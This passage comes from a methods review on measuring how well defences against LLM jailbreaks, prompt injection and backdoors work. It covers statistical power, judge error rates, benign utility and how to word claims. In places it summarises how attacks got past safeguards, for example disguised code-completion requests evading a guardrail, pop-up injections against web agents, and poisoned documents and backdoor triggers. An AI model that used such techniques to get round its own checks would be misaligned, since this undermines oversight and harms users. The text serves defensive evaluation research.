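Kaur calculated how often common benchmarks would detect a defence that halves a 1% success rate, if the systems with and without the defence were tested on separate samples. The chance is about 19% with the 400 requests in HarmBench and about 23% with the 520 in AdvBench. Raising it to 80% would require about 3,700 requests per arm. Pairing would reduce that number, but such a defence changes only about one verdict in 200, or about two in HarmBench.

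A score of zero may also mean that no attack took place. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model rejected the format of all 400 requests before processing them. ASB counted every rejected request as a failed attack and reported an ASR of 0%.

Kaur makes the more general point that the strength of the evidence from a test depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe systems. Suppose a team of testers would get harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. If the team would succeed 90% of the time against either kind of model, its failure leaves the odds unchanged.

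An attack with a high ASR can be a poor tool for comparing defences. If it breaks every defence at the full attempt budget, a smaller budget may show how they rank, though only at that budget.

### The best of many configurations

A researcher who tests many configurations will probably find some large gaps by luck. Suppose ten variants of an attack all have a true success rate of 30%, and the researcher tests each on its own sample of 200 requests. Each score has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so the highest of the ten will be about 35% on average, 5 points above the true rate.

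Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a leaderboard that scores 173 AI systems on 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly ranked the systems on random samples of the tasks and checked how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than that. Eleven other systems scored too close to the two tied for first place to be told apart from them.

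The same problem affects tests of significance. With a 5% threshold, one comparison in 20 will appear significant on average even if no real differences exist. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models, which form 21 pairs, and reports significant differences for 14 of them without correcting for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one, so most of the 14 are probably real, but readers can't tell which ones. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers ten models, which form 45 pairs.

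Holm's correction is a common remedy. It multiplies the smallest probability by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and stops at the first result that no longer meets the threshold. In the study of seven models, two of the differences had probabilities below 0.1%. Multiplied by 21, these stay below 5%, so both differences would remain significant.

The correction works only if researchers count every comparison they made, including the ones they left out of the paper. Someone who tries a defence with ten seeds and publishes only the best result has made ten comparisons.

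A researcher can also choose the best configuration on one set of cases and then test it on new ones. The new score doesn't benefit from luck in the choice of the first cases, but it may still benefit from luck in training. When Le and Cao divided their digit images into two halves, the classifiers that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other (the correlation was at least 0.97). The researcher would also have to train new models to find out whether a training method is better.

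## Does a real difference show that the defence works?

A drop in the attack success rate (ASR) that is too large to be chance may still be poor evidence for a defence. The defence may have had information in the test that it would not have in real use, or the defended system may no longer perform its normal tasks. Even a genuine improvement may apply to only one model or one kind of attack, and it may leave too much risk.

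### What the defence receives

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested defences against attacks that disguise a harmful request, for example as a code-completion task or a problem in formal logic. In deployment, a defence receives only the disguised text. A benchmark also stores the original request, and the test software can easily pass that to the defence instead. Zhang and colleagues ran each defence both ways, with the same 100 requests, attacks and judge, on two open models that handle text and images. They compared three defences:

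- WildGuard, a guardrail (a separate model that checks each request and either blocks it or passes it on unchanged)
- ECSO, which asks the main model whether its own answer is harmful and, if so, has it write a new answer with the image replaced by a caption
- SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the attacker's text several times and chooses among the resulting answers by a vote

The table shows the ASR for the code-completion attack on one of the models, InternVL3-8B.

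| Defence | No defence | Defence receives the original request | Defence receives the disguised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 57% | 1% | 48% |
| ECSO | 50% | 12% | 48% |
| SemanticSmooth | 57% | 3% | 2% |

ECSO has a different baseline because it does nothing unless the request includes an image, so the researchers attached an unrelated one.

Across both models and both disguises, WildGuard lowered the ASR by 38 to 59 points when it received the original requests, but by only 9 to 20 points when it received the disguised ones. Using the original requests had therefore made its benefit look roughly 2.5 to 6 times too large. ECSO's benefit had been as large as 38 points with the original requests, but with the disguised ones the changes ranged from −7 to +4 points and none was significant. SemanticSmooth scored about the same either way. The error also affected the ranking, since in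 the table WildGuard is slightly ahead of SemanticSmooth with the original requests but 46 points behind it with the disguised ones.

Rerunning the defence with only the text that the attacker sends reveals this error, which a larger sample or a better judge would not have done. Zhang and colleagues then traced the cause within ECSO by giving the original request to one stage at a time. Most of the effect came from the stage that writes the new answer. The stage that judges harmfulness, which they had expected to matter most, had no significant effect. For the code-completion attack, giving the original request to the writing stage alone lowered the ASR from 48% to 30% on InternVL3-8B and from 52% to 26% on the other model, Pixtral-12B. The model was then answering the plain request, so the test no longer measured protection against the disguised one.

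Another useful control is to count the guardrail's blocks separately from the main model's refusals. WildGuard returns a fixed message whenever it blocks a request, so the count is exact. It blocked 98 of every 100 original requests. With the disguised text, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100, and the main model refused another 34 to 44.

The number of blocked requests doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented, because some of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. In the table's last column, WildGuard blocked 28 requests but lowered the ASR by only 9 points. Researchers therefore need to run the same attack on the model without the guardrail.

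It is unclear how often published results contain this error. Zhang and colleagues read the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. They found several places where the mistake would be easy to make, but the only inflated results they identified were their own.

### Attacks that fail because the agent does nothing

Agent Security Bench counts an attack as stopped even if the agent calls no tools. In the four cases where a defence passed Bounite and Iklassov's margin test and lowered the ASR, between 35% and 69% of the stopped attacks ended without a tool call.

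The highest share came from instructional prevention on Mistral-Nemo-12B. Of the 110 attacks that succeeded only without the defence, 76 failed because the defended agent only wrote out a plan. The agent called a tool in 94.6% of cases without the defence and 40.8% with it. The defence may have had some further effect, since the ASR among cases with a tool call fell from 32.8% to 11.9%.

With delimiters, Qwen3.5-9B showed no such sign of better resistance. The agent called a tool in 44.2% of cases, down from 80.8%, but when it did call one, the attack succeeded about as often as before (26.0% against 24.5%). Fewer tool calls can therefore account for the whole drop in the ASR.

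The ASR among cases with a tool call is a useful check but not a fair comparison by itself, because the defence affects which cases are included. If an agent stops making tool calls mainly in the cases where it would have been easiest to hijack, the ASR among the remaining cases will fall even though the agent handles them exactly as before.

Instructional prevention also reduced success on ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate fell from 50.5% to 17.0%, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 33.5% to 18.0%. Mistral-Nemo-12B completed only 2.3% of its tasks with or without the defence, so its completion rate did not show that it had largely stopped acting. When an agent already fails most tasks, its completion rate may not reveal the harm a defence does.

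### Comparing defences at the same usefulness

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measures usefulness in two ways. Benign utility is the share of user tasks an agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes during one.

A defence's attack success rate (ASR) means little without its benign utility. In an invented example, defence X has an ASR of 10% and a benign utility of 40%, while defence Y has an ASR of 20% and a benign utility of 76%. If Y's developers made the agent refuse half of all tasks at random, its ASR would fall to 10% and its benign utility to 38%, almost the same as X's. Random refusals do not detect attacks, so X's lower ASR is no evidence that it recognises them better than Y does.

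A fairer comparison holds usefulness roughly constant, as Aerni and colleagues did when they compared privacy defences that were all at least 88% accurate. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports one agent configuration that allowed no harm in 36 attacked runs but completed only 12 of 24 benign runs, failing every one that used the network. Two others completed all 24 benign runs and allowed harm in four and two of the 36 attacked runs, respectively. It is fairer to compare these two with each other, although the numbers are too small to show which is safer. Both also completed the user's task in only about two thirds of the attacked runs, so completing every benign run does not guarantee that an agent stays useful under attack.

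Researchers can also compare the benign utility of defences with similar ASRs. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested three defences that restrict which actions an agent may take, and all three kept the ASR at or below 11% for every type of task. DRIFT lowered benign utility by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points.

Matching is easiest for detectors that give each input a score, because researchers can set the detectors' thresholds so that they all flag the same share of harmless inputs. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, did this for filters meant to keep poisoned documents away from a language model. They padded poisoned medical documents with shuffled words and tested a filter of their own. The filter still gave a random poisoned document a higher score than a random clean one about 95% of the time.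 It missed 32% of the poisoned documents with a threshold that flagged 5% of clean ones, and 98.6% with the threshold it would have used in practice.

A matched comparison shows which detector better separates good inputs from bad ones. A company that installs the detector also needs to know how it performs at the threshold in use. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 did not report the false positive rate at that threshold.

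How often a defence blocks harmless inputs also depends on which ones the researchers choose. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests but 78 of 100 harmless requests that other researchers had selected because they looked harmful. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding a single word common in attack texts raised refusals of harmless requests by 40% to 50%, while comparable neutral words did not.

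*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) shows how much a defence can increase false alarms. The researchers trained a detector on their own attacks, which use pop-ups on web pages. The training cut the success rate of attacks on a computer-use agent from 91.5% to zero, but it raised the false alarm rate on harmless versions of the pop-ups from 1.1% to 38.9%. For a browser agent, the false alarm rate rose to 76.7%. Benign tests should therefore include harmless inputs that resemble the attacks, as well as a sample of normal traffic to show how often such inputs occur.

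### A twin without the poison

Even when researchers measure how much accuracy a model loses after a defence is applied, they may misinterpret the cause. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons some of a model's training data so that a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, makes the model give the attacker's chosen label. Some defences try to remove the backdoor from the trained model, and benchmarks count any loss of accuracy on normal images as an effect of removing it. But the same procedure might make any model less accurate, including one with no backdoor.

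Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) add the missing control in *TARE*, which is unrelated to Bounite and Iklassov's method of the same name. They train a twin of the poisoned model with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, and apply the same defence to both. BackdoorBench, the software they use, does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twin's training data contain up to ten poisoned images. They use a twin only if the trigger works on it less than 5% of the time.

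The table shows the average loss of accuracy for four of the eight defences they tested against BadNets, a standard backdoor attack.

| Defence | Loss in the poisoned model (points) | Loss in the twin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

SAU and I-BAU reduced the twin's accuracy more than the poisoned model's, although the twin had no working backdoor to remove. Backdoor removal therefore does not fully explain the accuracy losses reported for these defences.

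Measuring each defence's loss from the twin's accuracy did not change the ranking of defences against any one attack, and none of the 28 pairs changed places. This is because all the defences start from the same poisoned model, so every loss shifts by the same amount. Subtracting each twin's loss from the reported loss would change the order, and would give I-BAU the smallest loss of the four instead of the largest. Xu and colleagues do not rank defences that way. The poisoned model was about two points less accurate than the twin to begin with, and nobody can tell how much of the result is due to that.

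The twin did change the interpretation of defences that seemed not to reduce accuracy. For three of its attacks, including one called WaNet, BackdoorBench uses a schedule that first lowers the learning rate after 100 passes through the data. Training stops at 100, so the rate is never lowered and the models are less accurate than they should be. A defence that trains the model further can then recover some of the missing accuracy.

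With the faulty schedule, fine-tuning and two related defences made the WaNet twin 1.84 points more accurate on average. After Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same defences made it 0.78 points less accurate. When Xu and colleagues gave the faulty schedule to the BadNets twin, the defences' average effect on its accuracy changed from a drop of 0.50 points to a gain of 2.08. The apparent gain therefore came from the schedule, not the attack.

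Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose backdoor defences and found two whose claims of no loss in accuracy depended on these models. One, on a defence called CGD, reported a gain of 3.4 points against WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran CGD on the twin, it gained 2.4 points there too.

### Does the gain carry over?

A good control can show that a defence caused an improvement in the test, but the improvement may not carry over to other conditions. On Pixtral-12B, WildGuard cut the ASR from 45% to zero when plain harmful requests were sent as text. When the same requests were sent as images, the ASR fell only from 60% to 59%, because WildGuard can't process images.

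An average over several models can hide that a defence makes some of them more vulnerable. In *INFUSE* (2026), a defence that transforms the agent's input lowered the average ASR of five models by 16.3 points but raised the ASR of GPT-4o-mini by 2.5 points and that of Qwen2.5-14B by 4.9. Delimiters lowered the ASR of all five models in *INFUSE*, but in Bounite and Iklassov's tests they raised that of Qwen3-8B by at least 18 points. The delimiters in *INFUSE* mark the material the agent reads, while those in the other study mark the user's task, so defences with the same name can have different effects.

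The software that runs the agent also matters. *INFUSE* took 456 successful attacks and repeated them in different agent software, with the same model, task and attack. Only 102 succeeded again, which shows that success in one setting is a weak guide to success in another. It does not show that the new software is safer, because some of the other attacks might also have failed on a second try in the original software, and the test could not detect attacks that work only in the new software.

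Results can also go out of date. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes an attack that beat a prompt-based defence on GPT-4.1-mini but no longer worked in later tests. By then the model followed the attacker's instruction 0% of the time even without a defence, so no defence could improve the result. The researchers could not establish whether the provider had changed the model or the test conditions had changed.

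### From half the risk to an acceptable risk

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the ASR against its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He objected to releasing an agent with that level of risk, but did not dispute the improvement.

That November, Anthropic reported that better safeguards had lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4%, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per test environment. The company still described a 1% rate as a "meaningful risk". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on that later model in 129 browser scenarios. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios, by the calculation used earlier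 for 50 failed attacks.

Two valid findings that a defence halves the attack success rate (ASR) can support different decisions. In an example with invented figures, each month two agents each save their owners $1,000 and face ten attacks, and each successful attack costs $500. A defence halves both agents' ASR without making them less useful.

| Agent | ASR | Expected monthly loss | Monthly value after losses |
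|---|---|---|---|
| A, no defence | 80% | $4,000 | −$3,000 |
| A, with defence | 40% | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| B, no defence | 2% | $100 | $900 |
| B, with defence | 1% | $50 | $950 |

The defence saves agent A's owner $2,000 a month, but the owner should still switch the agent off. Agent B was worth running even without the defence. If the defence costs $100 a month, B's owner should do without it, because it prevents only $50 of losses.

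The acceptable level also depends on the harm an attack can do. If each successful attack on agent B cost $20,000, the expected loss at an ASR of 1% would be $2,000 a month, and the agent would not be worth running even with the defence.

These decisions also depend on measuring the level correctly. Suppose the attack used to test agent B was weak, and a better one would succeed 60% of the time without the defence and 30% with it. The defence would still halve the ASR. But at the original cost of $500 per successful attack, the defended agent would lose its owner $500 a month instead of earning $950.

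## How should researchers report a relative result?

If a paper gives only two success rates, readers can't tell whether a real difference or unequal errors produced the gap between them. Researchers who report a relative result should therefore state:

- whether they claim a level, a difference or an order, because an error that ruins one of these may leave another intact
- the threat model and estimand of each arm, because two accurate scores can still measure different things
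- what they held equal and what they did not, including the effort they put into tuning each method and attacking each defence, because readers will otherwise credit the whole gap to the method
- the attempt budget of each arm, with a curve of success against budget where possible, because the order can change with the budget
- the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) in each arm, because a single accuracy figure can hide errors that favour one of them
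- a paired confidence interval for the gap, with the number of cases that changed in each direction, because the gap may be due to chance
- which details of the run they varied, such as seeds and tool order, and how far the gap moved, because a repeatable result may still depend on an arbitrary setting
- how well each arm performs its ordinary tasks, because a system that does nothing also resists attacks

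They should also save the prompts, responses and verdicts for every case, so that others can score them again with a better judge.

### Details that are easy to leave out

To interpret a budget, readers need to know what the score counts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports both the share of single automated attempts to attack a language model that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. In several domains, including cybersecurity, single attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios.

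Researchers should count judge errors separately for each arm of a comparison, because the way one model behaves can cause errors that are rare with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper whose two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found that an automatic judge can score well overall yet have very different error rates for different types of prompt. Crayton asked language models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, to test whether pressure from the user made them invent facts. Over 288 responses, the judge had an F1 score of 0.916, where 1 is perfect, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the type of prompt. With only 48 responses per type, this spread could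 be due to chance, and the reference labels came from another language model.

Researchers should report failed runs separately from failed attacks. When Bounite and Iklassov tested the delimiter defence on Mistral-Nemo-12B, the model's input format caused 64 to 71 of the 400 requests to fail before the model could respond. Agent Security Bench counted these as failed attacks and reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 30.0%, about the same as the 30.5% without the defence. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the ASR from 30.3% to 35.6%.

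Mistakes like these are hard to correct later without detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the saved data from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Nguyen and colleagues found that their own records did not fully specify which responses each judge had received, and they recommend saving the judge's version, instructions, raw scores and success threshold along with the responses. Some responses will be harmful, so a team may prefer to publish the verdicts and share the responses only with other researchers.

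### How unequal would the errors have to be?

In a tipping-point analysis, researchers work out how large an error would have to be to produce the measured gap if there were no true difference. Medical researchers use it when data are missing. In the trials that *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes, analysts add penalties to the estimated outcomes of patients with missing data until the trial's conclusion changes. According to *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, this kind of analysis suits researchers who struggle to say how large the error is likely to be.

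For a judge, the calculation follows from the formula for unequal error rates. If both arms have the same true success rate *a*, then

measured gap = *a* × (difference in TPR) + (1 − *a*) × (difference in FPR).

Suppose an attack gets one attempt at each of 400 cases, and the judge counts 40% of the attempts as successes without a defence and 28% with it. If the true success rate were 30% in both conditions and the judge's TPR were equal, its FPR would have to differ by 0.12 / 0.7, or about 17 points, to produce the 12-point gap. With a TPR of 0.9, for example, the judge would have to count nearly 19% of failed attempts as successes without the defence but only about 1% with it.

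The researchers then check whether their labelled sample rules this out. Suppose people label the responses to 200 randomly chosen cases in each arm, without knowing which arm each response came from.

| | Without defence | With defence | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures that the judge passed | 11 of 123 (8.9%) | 7 of 146 (4.8%) | 4.1 points (−2.0 to 10.3) |
| Real successes that the judge passed | 69 of 77 (89.6%) | 49 of 54 (90.7%) | −1.1 points (−11.4 to 9.2) |

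The FPR could plausibly differ by as much as 10.3 points, which is well short of 17. The conclusion doesn't depend on the assumed true rate of 30%. In the formula, the gap is a weighted average of the differences in TPR and FPR, so at least one difference must be 12 points or more to produce a gap of 12. Both intervals end below 12, so the judge's errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap at any true rate.

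Chance and judge error can also combine. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives a simulated medical example in which an error of 7.2 points on a patient questionnaire would reduce the estimated treatment effect to zero. An error of 4.7 points would be enough for the confidence interval to include zero.

In the invented example, suppose 79 cases changed in the defence's favour and 31 against it, which gives an interval of 7 to 17 points for the gap. At a true rate of 30%, an FPR difference of 10 points (0.07 / 0.7) would bring the lower end to zero, and the labels don't quite rule out a difference that large. The test is strict because the gap would disappear only if both it and the judge's errors were near the edge of their intervals.

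Comparing the human labels directly is also enough to support the order. People found 77 real successes without the defence and 54 with it, a gap of 11.5 points. The interval for that gap runs from about 2 to 21 points, even without using the pairing.

Crayton ran the same kind of check on 300 cases and got a different result. One kind of pressure raised the rate of invented facts by 9.3 points according to the automatic judge, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. Two other effects kept the same direction under the reference labels.

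A quicker calculation counts how many verdicts would have to change to erase the gap. In Crayton's study, 7 of 600 reference labels would have to change to erase the smallest effect, and 50 to erase the largest. In the invented example, the number is 48 of 800. The judge made 31 errors in the 400 labelled responses, so it probably made about 62 across all 800, enough to create the whole gap if every error had favoured the defence. But in the labelled sample the errors nearly cancelled out, with a net effect of one case. If the judge makes fewer errors than the number needed, the count is enough to rule out those errors as the explanation for the whole gap. Otherwise, the researchers have to look at the errors in each arm.

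A small change in the judge's error rates can easily reverse a small gap between two systems. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a new system that truly passes 65% of its tasks, two points more than the old one. The judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05 on the old system. If its TPR is three points lower on the new system and its FPR is the same, the measured pass rate is expected to fall by 0.25 points.

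The analysis also depends on good evidence about the errors that actually occur. *RAW* (2026), a study of how language models' refusals affect conversations, calculates how many wrong labels would reverse its results and compares this with how often a second automatic judge disagreed with the first. This check takes little effort, but the two judges may make the same mistakes. *Vitamin D and Calcium Supplement Use and High-Risk Breast Cancer* calculates how inaccurately participants would have to report their supplement use to reverse its finding, then argues from earlier studies that such errors are unlikely. Relying on earlier studies is risky in an adversarial experiment because a new attack may produce responses unlike any used to test the judge.

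The same reasoning applies to weak attacks. In the invented example, the attack failed in 288 of the 400 cases against the defended agent. A better attack that also succeeded in 48 of these, or one in six, would erase the gap. More labelling can't rule that out, so the researchers have to attack the defended agent again with different methods.

### What existing recommendations have in common

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues asked researchers who propose a defence to state a precise threat model, attack the defence with full knowledge of how it works, and release their code and models. Their advice concentrates on the strength of the attack because it was mainly for image classifiers, where it is easy to tell whether an attack succeeded.

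Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers testing language models define what they are measuring, choose estimands whose comparison would support their claim, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's performance separately for each model and jailbreak.

Nguyen and colleagues build on this with a much longer list of recommendations. Besides the matched baseline described earlier, they ask researchers to report the number of calls to every model involved and to repeat the whole experiment. They also recommend using different judges to guide an attack and to score it, because the search may find attacks that the first judge scores highly but that don't produce a harmful answer.

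The one-page reporting card from Bounite and Iklassov covers the software that runs the test. It lists the seeds, the keys used to generate any random tool orders, and a fingerprint of the test code. It also records the share of failed runs, how often the agent used any tool, and how many verdicts changed when the researchers repeated a run unchanged and when they varied each detail.

All of these recommendations ask researchers to say exactly what their claim covers and to keep enough information for others to check it. The two sets have different gaps, so a researcher who followed only one could miss the problem that the other addresses. Bounite and Iklassov accept the benchmark's own test of success, so a result could pass all their checks even if the judge is biased. Chouldechova and colleagues focus mainly on bias, not chance, so their four recommendations do not specifically ask for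 repeated runs.

Crayton adds a rule for acting on the results. Researchers decide how much judge bias they will tolerate before they see the results. They then keep, weaken or reject the claim, or set it aside if the evidence cannot settle it. This makes it harder to excuse a failed check afterwards.

Definitions and settings are easy to report. Human labels, repeated runs and attacks designed for each defence take much more time or money. Crayton's check on 300 cases took 2,400 ratings, because two language models each rated the responses to four prompts per case. Human raters would have cost far more. Crayton also estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between FPRs of about 20% and 30% takes about 292 real failures per arm. For Bounite and Iklassov, running both arms of a comparison with eight tool orders took 8 to 38 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). The work needed to design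 a new adaptive attack is harder to predict, because it depends on how long someone takes to find the defence's weakness.

### Model wording

The two paragraphs below report the invented experiment from the tipping-point example. The first overstates the results, and the claims that differ between the two are in bold.

> Our defence **makes agents 30% safer**, cutting the attack success rate from 40% to 28%. Automated judges are imperfect, but **we used the same judge for both agents, so the comparison is unaffected**. The improvement is statistically significant and **shows that the defence is ready for use**.

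> With one attempt at each of the same 400 cases, our attack **succeeded less often against the defended agent than against the undefended one**. The judge counted 28% and 40% of attempts as successes, a paired difference of 12 points (95% interval 7 to 17). We adapted the attack to each agent separately. A second run with a new seed and tool order gave a difference of 11 points. **People labelled 200 responses from each arm without knowing its source, and the judge's error rates differed too little to explain the gap.** Both agents completed about 70% of their ordinary tasks. **We claim only the order. We do not know how often a real attacker would succeed, so these results do not show whether the defended agent is safe enough to use.**

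The first paragraph draws a conclusion about safety from the ratio between two scores. The second gives the scores but bases its claim on which is higher. It also uses a measurement of the judge instead of an assumption, and it leaves the decision about use to someone who knows what level of risk is acceptable.

Other results need different wording:

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The order is supported but the level is not | "Attack P succeeded more often than attack Q against this model, with ten attempts each. Our scores are not estimates of how often either attack would succeed in real use." |
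| Each arm ran only once | "P scored higher than Q in this experiment." |
| Changing the tool order could produce a gap of this size | "We could not separate the effect of the defence from the effect of the tool order." |
| Neither defence let any attack through | "This attack was too weak to show which defence is better." |

The second row follows the advice of Nguyen and colleagues, who treat differences measured without repeated runs as descriptions of what happened. For the third row, Bounite and Iklassov use the phrase "not attributable at this margin" and stress that it does not mean the defence had no effect.

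### What a small group can afford

One could reasonably object that only large laboratories have the resources to do all this. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* argues that researchers have often run many configurations already, so the extra work is mostly in reporting them. This answers the objection well for settings, variants and budget curves, but not for human labels or repeated runs, which a small group may not have at all.

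A group that wants to claim only a ranking can do much less. It could run two arms on the same 100 cases, with one attempt per case, and have people label all 200 responses without knowing which arm they came from. At a minute each, this takes a little over three hours. The group then doesn't need an automatic judge or estimates of its error rates, though a second person should label some of the responses to measure how often people disagree.

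If the outcome changed in one arm's favour in 20 cases and in the other's in 5, the gap would be 15 points, with an interval of about 6 to 24. The group should then repeat both arms with a different seed and, for agents, a different tool order. The four runs would contain 400 cases, and Bounite and Iklassov ran that many in 0.5 to 2.4 GPU-hours.

This, together with the saved outputs and a clearly stated threat model and settings, is about the minimum needed to support an ordering. It is enough only when the gap is large. If 15 cases had changed one way and 10 the other, the gap would be 5 points and the interval would run from about −5 to 15, which includes zero. The result would also apply only to a single attempt, and it would not be a reliable estimate of the absolute scores.

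Researchers who propose a new defence must also attack it with a method designed to beat it. If they lack the resources for this, they should claim only that the defence did better against the fixed attack they used, and release the defence so that others can try to break it.

Some useful findings need no comparison. For example, one confirmed successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teamers often look for examples of harmful behaviour without trying to measure how common it is.
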